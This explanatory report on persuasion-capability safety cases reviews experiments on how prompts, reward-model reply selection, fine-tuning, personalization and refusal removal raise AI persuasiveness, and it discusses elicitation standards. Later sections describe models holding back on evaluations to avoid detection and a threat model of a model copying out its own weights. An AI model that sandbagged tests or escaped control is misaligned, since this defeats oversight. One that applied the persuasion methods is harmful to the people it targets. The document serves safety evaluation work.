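*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses a simulated experiment on support for greenhouse gas regulation to illustrate the general problem. The message changes the underlying attitudes of Democrats and Republicans by the same amount, but its effect on a yes-or-no answer differs between the parties because different numbers of people start near the line between yes and no. So although the 48 percent figure is good evidence that many people changed sides, it is weak evidence that anyone's attitude changed drastically.

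Average shifts among opponents avoid this problem. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training in their experiments would move opinion by 15.9 pp overall and by 26.5 pp among people who initially disagreed. The average shift among initial opponents would therefore exceed a 20 pp upper bound that held for the overall average. The difference arises partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

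Other traits seem to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed AI's lead over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The lead was 8.7 pp for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for those at the 75th. It was also slightly larger for people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp against 5.4 pp). These figures measure the gap between AI and humans, so they don't directly show how AI's own effect varies. If a group were unusually easy for anyone to persuade, AI and humans could both have larger effects on it, leaving the gap unchanged.

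A null result from a subgroup comparison is also easy to overread. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that its effects did not vary significantly by strength of partisanship, hostility to the other party or trust in AI. But comparing effects between subgroups takes far more participants than measuring one overall effect. Researchers can also only compare subgroups they asked about. In a policy survey, they have no reason to ask who is in debt or newly bereaved, which might matter a great deal to a scammer.

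### Harms that need only a few people

Fraud is the clearest case where a small average effect can still mean serious harm. Suppose a scammer uses a model to contact 10,000 people and ten of them hand over their savings. This raises the share who pay by only 0.1 percentage points, which a persuasion experiment with a confidence interval of plus or minus 1.5 points couldn't distinguish from zero. An attack on an AI company may require persuading even fewer people, perhaps one employee with the right access.

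For such harms, a developer needs a limit on the success rate, and the limit has to be very low. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each task in a set of manipulation tests. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. The developer needs this to be at most 1 percent:

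0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

That means 4,603 trials for each task with no successes. One success raises the requirement to about 6,600 trials, and two raise it to about 8,400. This is expensive but possible. At the pay and typical conversation length in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, 4,603 conversations would cost about £13,000 in participant wages. Their four experiments combined had only enough conversations to test four tasks.

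However, a fairly safe model would usually fail the test. If its true success rate were 0.05 percent, half the permitted level, it would have only a 10 percent chance of completing 4,603 trials without a success. It would need a true rate of around 1 in 44,000 to have a 90 percent chance of passing. A developer who plans for the minimum number of trials is therefore counting on the model's success rate being far below the threshold.

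The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a company tests the model on 46 employees, with 100 attempts on each, and every employee either always resists or nearly always gives in. If all 4,600 attempts fail, the company has learned only that those 46 people resist. The 99 percent upper limit on the share of susceptible employees is 9.5 percent, nearly a hundred times the threshold. A success rate is also an average over people, and a manipulator who can try many people will eventually reach the susceptible ones.

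Passing the test doesn't make a successful attack unlikely in deployment, where there may be many more attempts. With a true success rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 independent attempts would produce ten successes on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. The probability is lower if the attempts all target the same few people or repeat the same trick, because such attempts tend to fail together.

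Dassanayake and colleagues give another illustrative top-level claim for a safety case, that the probability of the model copying its own weights (the files that make up the model) out of the company is at most one in a million per year. If the model made 10,000 attempts a year and any success let it escape, each attempt could have at most a one in ten billion chance of working. Showing this by experiment would take about 46 billion trials without a success. A threshold of 0.1 percent per attempt can support the top-level claim only if attempts are extremely rare or something else stops the successful ones, and then the safety case no longer rests on the model's inability.

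### Harms that an average does bound

A limit on the average effect is enough to limit the harm when the harm depends only on the total change. The total effect on a group is the average effect times the number of people, however unevenly the model affects them. Elections come close to this case because every vote counts the same. If 100,000 people in an electorate of a million talk to a model that favors one candidate, and the average effect on that candidate's share among them is at most 3 percentage points, the candidate gains at most 3,000 votes. The gain is the same whether 3,000 people switch to the candidate or 10,000 switch to the candidate and 7,000 switch away. In a two-way race, the gap between the candidates changes by at most 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percent of the electorate.

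With money, the distribution of losses matters as well as the total. Ten people losing £50,000 each is worse than 10,000 people losing £50 each, although the total is the same. Whenever harm grows faster than the size of the change, a bound on the average effect underestimates the possible harm, even if the number of users is known.

Even for elections, the developer has to measure the average effect in votes, or at least in stated voting intentions, rather than in points of agreement. If 20 percent of voters are just short of the midpoint between two candidates, a shift of 3 points in everyone's attitude could change 20 percent of the votes. The developer also has to measure the average among the people the campaign will approach. A campaign that talks only to its opponents may have a larger effect per conversation than the overall average, as the gap between 15.9 and 26.5 pp suggests.

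## Prompting and fine-tuning models to persuade

The upper-bound argument assumes that the model persuaded about as well as anyone could get it to. For persuasion, elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability) mostly means writing better instructions, training the model further, or picking out its best replies.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each of these methods adds to a model's persuasiveness, along with the effects of personal data and model size.

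### How the 2025 study compared methods

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. As in the 2026 experiments, UK adults from Prolific rated a political statement before and after a conversation. These experiments used 19 models, and the persuasive conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes.

The study involved 42,357 people, who are counted as 76,977 participants because many joined more than one experiment. Ten of the 707 issues came from YouGov polls. The team built the rest from YouGov's list of topics and from statements that GPT-4o drafted, half of them liberal and half conservative.

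For each conversation, software randomly chose the model, any extra training, the persuasion strategy, and whether the model would see personal data. Each method's gain is therefore an average over many combinations of the other methods. This makes the estimate precise, but the gain in a particular combination could be quite different.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and talking to the model added another 2.9 pp. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6 pp. A developer that tested only written messages would miss about a third of the effect of a conversation.

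### Prompts

The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six other prompts each added a strategy from research on political persuasion:

- Information: present plenty of facts and evidence.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's own views before arguing.
- Storytelling: use personal experiences and narratives.
- Norms: show that other people, especially similar ones, agree.
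- Moral reframing: connect the position to the person's moral values.
- Debate: use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.

The eighth prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The information prompt had the largest effect, at 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. Averaged across the experiments, its advantage was 2.29 pp (95 percent interval 1.84 to 2.75). The second-best prompt added 1.37 pp. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such strategies may work better when humans use them, for example if people see AI as less empathetic. A developer that chose a sophisticated strategy from the psychology literature could therefore lower its measured effect while believing it had made the test harder to pass.

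The gain from the information prompt was larger for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With this prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. But the share of its claims that fact-checking software rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

The best prompt for changing opinions may not be the best for changing behavior. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used the information strategy for policy questions. For fundraising, they had the model explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had found dense information less effective at getting people to act politically.

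### Training on successful conversations

The 2025 team collected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from its first experiment and fine-tuned two Llama models on them, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Llama is an open model, so anyone can download and retrain it. The training increased the persuasive effect by only 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

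One likely reason is that a conversation can end in a large shift even if the model didn't argue well. The participant may have been easy to persuade, or may have moved the slider carelessly. Training only on successes doesn't separate the parts of a conversation that caused the shift from the parts that didn't.

By contrast, the more recent *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made a small Llama model more persuasive. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites, which made it stop refusing requests to persuade. Among 835 Americans who read texts on ten political issues, fine-tuning on persuasive arguments then raised the average opinion change from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more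 and less persuasive arguments had no detectable additional effect.

This is weak evidence that fine-tuning would make an ordinary chatbot more persuasive. The comparison was with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so the gain may show only that the model learned to argue for a claim at all. GPT-4 was given a persuasive prompt and each reader's personal details but did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.1 pp effect of GPT-4o's messages in the 2025 study. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister the experiment, and their supplementary regression is inconsistent with their group averages. In the regression, the final training stage is 0.12 below the previous one for readers with typical initial opinions, while the group averages are almost identical.

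Conversations with real people are expensive to collect, so some researchers train models to persuade simulated people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters through conversations with a larger model that played a person with a hidden psychological profile. Another model judged the outcome. The training used 1,800 invented scenarios and no human participants. But this method rewards whatever persuades a simulated person, and in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, success with AI targets was a poor predictor of success with humans, so a developer would still have to measure the gain in persuasiveness on people.

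### Choosing among candidate replies

The 2025 team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, using 56,283 earlier conversations, including many that had failed to persuade. They called this a reward model. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method doesn't require retraining the persuading model.

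This added 2.32 pp to a starting effect of 7.3 pp for the two Llama models. It added an average of only 0.63 pp to a starting effect of 9.8 pp for models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively.

A simple model of the selection helps to explain the difference. If the persuasive effects of the candidates follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is

gain = *r* × *s* × *e*(*k*)

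Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and *r* is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. *e*(*k*) is how far the best of *k* random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If a model writes nearly the same reply every time, *s* is close to zero and even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues propose this as an explanation for the small gain in frontier models, whose replies may be more consistent.

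The formula also implies that extra candidates help less and less. Going from 12 to 20 raises the expected gain by about 15 percent. The team used 12 candidates in its second experiment and 20 in its third, and the gain for frontier models went from −0.08 to 0.80 pp. The extra candidates can't explain that increase, but chance nearly can, because the p-value of 0.864 for the −0.08 pp estimate implies a 95 percent interval from about −1.0 to 0.8 pp. The second experiment was therefore too imprecise to rule out the gain in the third.

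In both experiments, the reward model chose only among replies to the same prompt. The team expects that choosing across prompts would have produced a larger gain, because the replies would have varied more.

The small Llama model improved the most, from about 6 to 9 pp, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning it on persuasive conversations did little. The gain came from a reward model, itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, that chose the small model's words at every turn. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But a manipulator with only a laptop would need a much smaller reward model, which might choose less well.

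### Model size and the developer's own training

The study measured a model's size by its compute, the amount of calculation used to train it on text before any refinement. To isolate the effect of size, the team gave a range of open models the same general training in conversation. In the first experiment, their persuasive effects ranged from 1.2 pp for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 8.7 pp for the largest Llama. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25).

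Among models that their developers had trained for conversation, the same increase added only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no clear relationship with size. Pooling all the models gives 1.59 pp per tenfold increase, or about 3.2 pp for a hundredfold increase.

A developer's later training can change how persuasive a model is. In the experiment, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model moved opinion by 6.3 pp with the researchers' general training and by 8.7 pp with its developer's training. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 pp, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The share of claims rated accurate was 12.5 pp lower for the more persuasive version. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, or whether anyone there was trying to affect persuasion.

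### Personal data

Personalization means giving the model information about the person it is talking to. The team tried three methods. The first added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt. The second added personal details, such as age, political party and trust in AI, to the fine-tuning data. The third gave similar details to the reward model so it could select the reply most likely to persuade that person.

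Together, these methods added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to a starting effect of 8.5 pp, and no single method added more than 1 pp. This suggests that arguments that persuade one person mostly persuade others too, so there is little to gain from tailoring them.

Some studies report larger effects of personalization, but they don't always measure the same thing. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. They describe the comparison as being with a human persuader who had no personal data, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

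The 2025 study gave its models a short profile of a stranger. A chatbot with months of someone's conversations could tailor its arguments much more closely, so 0.43 pp is not an upper bound on what closer tailoring might add.

### The best combination

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the average opinion change for each combination of AI model, prompt, training and personalization. They used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, then calculated the actual effect of those conversations. The predictions for each conversation came from a model fitted to other parts of the data. Otherwise, the team would have picked some combinations that had done well only by chance, and the estimate would have been too high.

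This produced the 15.9 pp estimate, compared with 9.4 pp for the average persuasive conversation. The figure for initial opponents is 26.1 pp in the final manuscript, down from 26.5 pp in the July 2025 preprint. Judging by the standard errors elsewhere in the study, individual ratings vary by about 16 points after adjustment for first ratings, so an average over 500 conversations has a sampling error of about ±1.4 points.

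The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp across all prompts. Adding 2.3 pp for the information prompt, 0.6 pp for the reward model and 0.4 pp for personalization gives 15.1 pp, which is close to the 15.9 pp estimate. This check is rough because the 11.8 pp already includes some conversations with the information prompt, but it suggests that the methods' effects roughly add together. The 15.9 pp estimate covers only combinations that the team tried, so it doesn't establish whether anyone could achieve much more.

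### Checkable claims

In the 500 most promising conversations, AI made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, four times as many as usual. Fact-checking software rated 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims is a large part of what makes AI persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Claim counts accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training.

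The number of claims explains the gains from some methods better than others. The reward model raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 pp. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims.

The effect of a prompt that asks for facts is also hard to interpret, because the prompt changes more than the number of facts. It may change the tone of the conversation, the length of the replies or the choice of argument. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by restricting AI to the debaters' message length and speed. AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The restricted version averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds. The models didn't keep to a word limit reliably,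 so the team adjusted the requested length every day until the overall average was close to the debaters'.

The restriction reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 pp and the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. It also eliminated AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of their conversation partner fell most for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by roughly half as much, and the restricted AI seemed more human. Conversations had almost as many turns as without the restriction, so AI hadn't simply lost people's attention.

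These results fit the idea that AI persuades through the volume of information, but the test changed message length and speed along with the number of claims. A participant who waits 90 seconds for a reply has time to think of objections, and that alone might weaken the effect. When the team analyzed word count and claim count together, claims had the stronger link to persuasion, which supports the idea, but the team did not randomly assign the number of claims.

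Even if claims do cause the effect, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. With 25 fewer claims, the effect fell by 4.2 pp, or about 0.17 pp per claim, little more than half the rate in the 2025 study. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, the 2026 figures imply that going from 37 claims to 74 would add about 2.6 pp. This extrapolates well beyond the data, however, and readers can absorb only a limited number of claims.

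False claims don't seem to be what makes a model more persuasive. When the team told the largest Llama model to use made-up information in 2025, its claims became slightly less accurate, but its persuasive effect didn't increase (estimated change −0.73 pp, p = 0.157). So a developer may not need to make its model lie to get a high measured effect.

### Prompting or training

The table compares the gains in the 2025 study with what each method requires.

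| Method | Gain (pp) | Starting effect (pp) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 | 8.3 | A paragraph of instructions |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26, not significant | About 7 | Thousands of successful conversations and access to the model's parameters |
| Reward model with open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | Tens of thousands of conversations, and at least 12 candidates per reply |
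| Reward model with frontier models | 0.63 | 9.8 | The same |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 8.5 | Information about each person |
| Ten times more compute | 1.59 | 10.6 | A new and much larger model |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 | 8.6 | The developer's own training methods |

For a frontier model, the information prompt increased persuasion more than three times as much as the reward model did, and it cost almost nothing to use. Finding the best prompt is more expensive. If ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, a developer needs about 4,000 conversations per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point. The reward model's training data cost far more, because 56,283 conversations of 9 minutes each, at £12 an hour, come to about £100,000 in participant pay, excluding computing.

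A reward model makes more sense for someone with a small open model, where it added about as much persuasion as the best prompt and could be combined with it. A manipulator who wants to avoid a company's safeguards is also in this position, but would need data on how much real conversations changed people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their 2026 transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

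The 0.63 pp measures the benefit of choosing among the replies that a model already writes, so it doesn't show that training adds little to frontier models. The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of these models because their developers keep the parameters private. A developer can retrain its own model, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that this could add several percentage points. A developer making a safety case therefore has a potentially stronger method than any the outside researchers could test on its model.

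The developer also can't assume that a new model will show the gains in the table, so it has to run the comparison again on the model it plans to release. The benefit of a reward model depends on how much the new model's replies vary, and the benefit of the information prompt depends on how many more claims the new model makes when asked for facts. A model that already fills its replies with evidence may gain little from the prompt. Another may gain more than any model in the 2025 study, just as the newer GPT-4o gained more than its predecessor.

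## When elicitation is sufficient

No experiment can prove that a test came close to the model's best performance, because nobody can test every way of using a model. At some point the developer has to stop and argue that further work would add little. METR, a research organization that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, set a fairly modest standard in its elicitation guidelines (2024). Evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do significantly better.

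METR presented its guidelines as informed guesses and had in mind tasks such as programming, which a model can easily attempt many times. But every attempt in a persuasion experiment needs a human participant, which weakens each of the usual reasons for thinking that elicitation is sufficient.

### Gains that level off

If each round of elicitation improves performance less than the one before, the model may be close to its limit. METR's stopping rule follows this idea. Evaluators find out why the model fails on a set of practice tasks and fix what they can. They stop when they have addressed every major type of failure, or the top five if new types keep appearing. Then they run the final test on different tasks.

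Failures are hard to diagnose this way in a persuasion experiment. The log of a failed hacking attempt usually shows which command went wrong, but a transcript may not show why a participant moved by 3 points instead of 15. The same conversation might have moved someone else by 30.

It is also hard to tell whether the gains have leveled off. Suppose a developer tries a new prompt on 500 people and the old prompt on another 500. If the standard deviation of ratings is about 16 points, as it seems to have been in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the difference between the prompts has a 95 percent interval of about ±2 points. Distinguishing a prompt that adds a full point from one that adds nothing takes thousands of conversations with each prompt.

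Even a real plateau may apply to only one elicitation method. A team that had only fine-tuned the open models in 2025 would have missed the much larger gain from a reward model.

A developer could search more cheaply by trying 1,000 prompts on AI models that simulate voters, then testing the best ones on people. If the simulated results had a correlation of 0.5 with real effects, the prompt that scored best in simulation would typically be 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than an average prompt. Testing only eight prompts on people, and measuring their effects without error, would typically find one 1.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.2, the simulated search's advantage over an average prompt falls to about 0.6 standard deviations. The developer therefore has to measure the correlation, and Shanghai AI Lab's results with AI targets suggest that it may be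 low.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the newest official guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It similarly recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. But it covers only tests graded by software, so it doesn't help a developer decide how many strategies to try on people.

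### Agreement between teams

METR suggests having a second team try to beat the first team's result. Suppose a better strategy exists and each team has a 30 percent chance of finding it. Five independent teams would all miss it 17 percent of the time. If they all read the same papers and try the same ideas, all five could miss it close to 70 percent of the time.

Persuasion researchers read the same papers, and some work on several of the main studies. The 2025 experiments showed that emphasizing facts works well, so other teams have had good reason to start there. If they all end up with a prompt that asks for facts, it may be because nothing works better or because nobody tried very hard to find an alternative.

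Sampling error can also make two teams appear to agree. If each measures its best effect with a standard error of 0.7 pp, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects is about ±1.9 pp wide on either side of the estimate. Both teams could report 14 pp even though one team's strategy was nearly 2 pp stronger.

### Effort matched to a misuser's

Perhaps the developer only has to put as much effort into elicitation as the people who might misuse the model would. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, recommends this kind of comparison. Malicious users differ in prompting skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A safety case could specify a particular user, such as a political consultancy with £1 million to spend, and claim that the model would be no more persuasive when used by that consultancy than it was in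 the test.

The institute cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. At the 2025 study's rate of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase, that corresponds to 1.1 to 2.1 pp of persuasion, slightly less than the gain from the information prompt. This comparison doesn't show that the prompt already provides most of what elicitation can offer, because the research concerned other abilities and reported typical gains rather than the maximum.

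Researchers who spend as much as the consultancy may still not search as well, because they have to recruit and pay participants. A campaign or a scammer can try prompts on its real targets and see which ones bring in money. With 100,000 conversations, it could test 50 prompts on 2,000 people each while measuring the outcome it cares about. The 2025 study, which also compared models and training methods, tested only eight prompts.

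### The best tested prompt and the best untested one

When a developer tests several prompts and reports the largest effect, the reported effect tends to be too high. The winning prompt is usually better than average, but it has usually been lucky too. If the true effects of *k* prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the experiment measures each with standard error SE, the winner's effect is too high on average by

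excess = *e*(*k*) × SE² / √(σ² + SE²)

The factor *e*(*k*), from the formula for choosing among replies, is 1.42 for eight prompts. With σ = 1 pp and SE = 0.7 pp, the winning prompt will appear to be 1.7 pp better than a typical prompt but will really be 1.2 pp better. The excess is about 0.6 pp.

Researchers normally correct this overestimate by testing the winner again on new people. For an upper bound, an overestimate is on the safe side, so a developer might be tempted to leave it in as extra margin.

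But someone else may write a better prompt than any of the eight. If misusers try 1,000 prompts of similar quality, the best should be about 3.2 pp more persuasive than a typical one. The developer's figure, though inflated by chance, is then still 1.5 pp too low. Testing the same eight prompts on far more people would increase the shortfall to 1.8 pp, because it would remove that inflation.

Luck can't have mattered much in the 2025 study. The standard error for each prompt's advantage over the basic one was only about 0.23 pp, so if all the prompts had been equally good, chance would have raised the top prompt's measured advantage by about 0.3 pp. The information prompt beat the next best by 0.9 pp. The more serious concern is how persuasive the untested prompts might be. The bell curve is only a rough guide to that, because misusers don't choose prompts at random and can learn from each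 attempt, and a few prompts may be far better than the rest. In an older post, Apollo Research cites a 2023 experiment in which slight changes to a prompt's formatting shifted some open models' accuracy by up to 76 pp. That experiment didn't measure persuasion, but if one unusual prompt mattered as much for persuasion, a test of eight prompts would probably miss it.

A prompt can also fit the test too closely. Instructions that a developer has adjusted until they work on ten policy issues may work less well on an eleventh. METR treats it as a warning sign when scores are much higher on the practice tasks than on the final ones. A developer can guard against this by using one set of people and issues to choose the prompt and another to measure its effect. The international network also wants evaluators to record every change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results.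 Without that record, a reviewer can't tell how many prompts the developer tried before choosing the one it reported.

### Refusals and the conspiracy experiments

A model that refuses to argue for a position won't persuade anyone of it, however persuasive it could be. METR classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures because a little further training would probably remove them. It tells evaluators to fix such failures or count the attempt as a success. Counting a refusal as a success doesn't work for persuasion, because the result is the number of points the participant moved, and nobody knows how far they would have moved if the model had tried.

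*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much refusals matter. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to an AI model that argued either for or against the theory, then asked for a second rating. Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to make up evidence.

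Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had another conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. On average, the correction more than reversed the effect of the first conversation. The study had no comparison group that talked about an unrelated topic, because earlier work with this design had found almost no change in such groups.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did | Change in belief (pp) |
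|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 85% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards increased its measured effect by only 1.7 pp, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.9, so the data are consistent with no change. This is likely because the standard model almost never refused. However, the comparison is imperfect because Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately, and the two versions evidently differed in more than their willingness to argue for conspiracies. The version without safeguards wrote about 820 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard model.

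GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against the theory when told to argue for it, and people believed the theory less afterward. A developer that tested only this version could truthfully report an effect below zero. That would be good evidence that the model's safeguards work, but it wouldn't support an inability argument.

Occasional refusals lower the effect in a less obvious way. The average combines the conversations in which the model tried with those in which it didn't:

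measured effect = *c* × effect when it tries + (1 − *c*) × effect when it doesn't

Here *c* is the share of conversations in which the model tries, which was 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the remaining conversations moved people about 14 points away from the theory, as such conversations did in the third experiment, the effect when Gemini tried would be about 20 pp rather than 16.1. This correction is rough because a model may refuse most often on the least plausible theories, which could also be the hardest to argue for.

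A high value of *c* doesn't show that the model did its best, either. The researchers judged whether a model was trying from its first substantial reply, so a model that started reasonably and then argued half-heartedly would still count as having tried.

In the third experiment, when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its effect fell by almost two-thirds. Some of the drop came from refusals, but even when the model argued for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's. In the 2025 study, by contrast, telling a model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive on political issues. The results probably differ because people can make a decent case for most political positions with true facts, whereas fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of these conspiracy theories false. A developer that forbids lying in its test could therefore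 get an upper bound that is far too low for anyone who wants to use the model to spread falsehoods.

A developer who tests only harmless positions to avoid refusals may underestimate how persuasive a model is. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people 17.1 pp when it argued against conspiracy theories and 23.2 pp when it argued for them, so testing only the harmless position would have given an estimate about 6 pp too low. The approach would have worked for GPT-4o, which moved people about as far when it argued against the theories (12.1 pp without safeguards and 12.9 pp with them) as when it argued for them.

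### Models that hold back

If a model recognized that a persuasion experiment was a test and deliberately underperformed, this would be hard to notice, because a slightly weaker argument looks like any other argument and participants' responses vary a lot.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is strategically holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be doing so. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident in the results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. METR might worry more if future models show much less misbehavior, because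 those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Worst-case fine-tuning as a precedent

OpenAI has gone further in estimating what a determined misuser could achieve, though not for persuasion. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release. They took the role of an adversary with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

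OpenAI first trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing. On one biology test, the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. Once its refusals were removed and it was trained further in biology, the model beat the human expert baseline. The cybersecurity model improved much less. It had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The team also tried training on successful attempts, letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and giving it many attempts at each task. They reported that none of these methods gained more than 4 percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3, an OpenAI model already rated below the company's "High" danger level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach "High"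 either.

This is a much better basis for an upper bound than a handful of prompts. The safety case can specify the imagined misuser, and the team probably had better training methods than most real misusers. But Wallace and colleagues caution that they may not have reached the model's maximum. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training.

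A developer could do the same for persuasion, but the training would be harder. Software can grade attempts at the same hacking challenge thousands of times, but a person can hear the case for a policy for the first time only once. The developer would therefore have to train the model against a reward model and then test the result on people. If the reward model were poor, the model's persuasiveness would level off well below its real maximum. The developer would also need an equivalent of o3, meaning a model whose persuasiveness it had already measured and judged acceptable.

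### Public and private weights

A developer has to do more elicitation if it releases the model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI's model card therefore says that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could modify the model. For persuasion, this means removing refusals and training the model to persuade before measuring its effect. Users may still find better methods after the release, so the developer has to allow for this in the margin.

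When the weights are private, users can only do what the developer's service allows. They can write any prompt, and they can fine-tune the model if the developer offers that. They can also generate several replies and use their own reward model to pick one, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with closed models. An inability argument that leaves out fine-tuning also depends on nobody stealing the weights. METR lists theft and modification by the developer's own employees among the reasons for measuring what a model could do with further work.

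Private weights also make it harder for outsiders to check the result, because only the developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse. METR got a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning from OpenAI for its evaluation. In return, OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. If a university team repeats a developer's experiment through the ordinary service and finds a smaller effect, the model may simply have refused more often.

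## One conversation and repeated use

Researchers who measure opinions once, right after a single conversation, miss two opposing effects. People drift back toward their earlier opinions, but each new conversation can build on what remains of the persuasion from previous ones. A single-session effect is a safe upper bound for someone who talks to a persuasive model once, but whether it is one for a regular user depends on how much of the effect remains when the next conversation starts.

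### How fast opinions drift back

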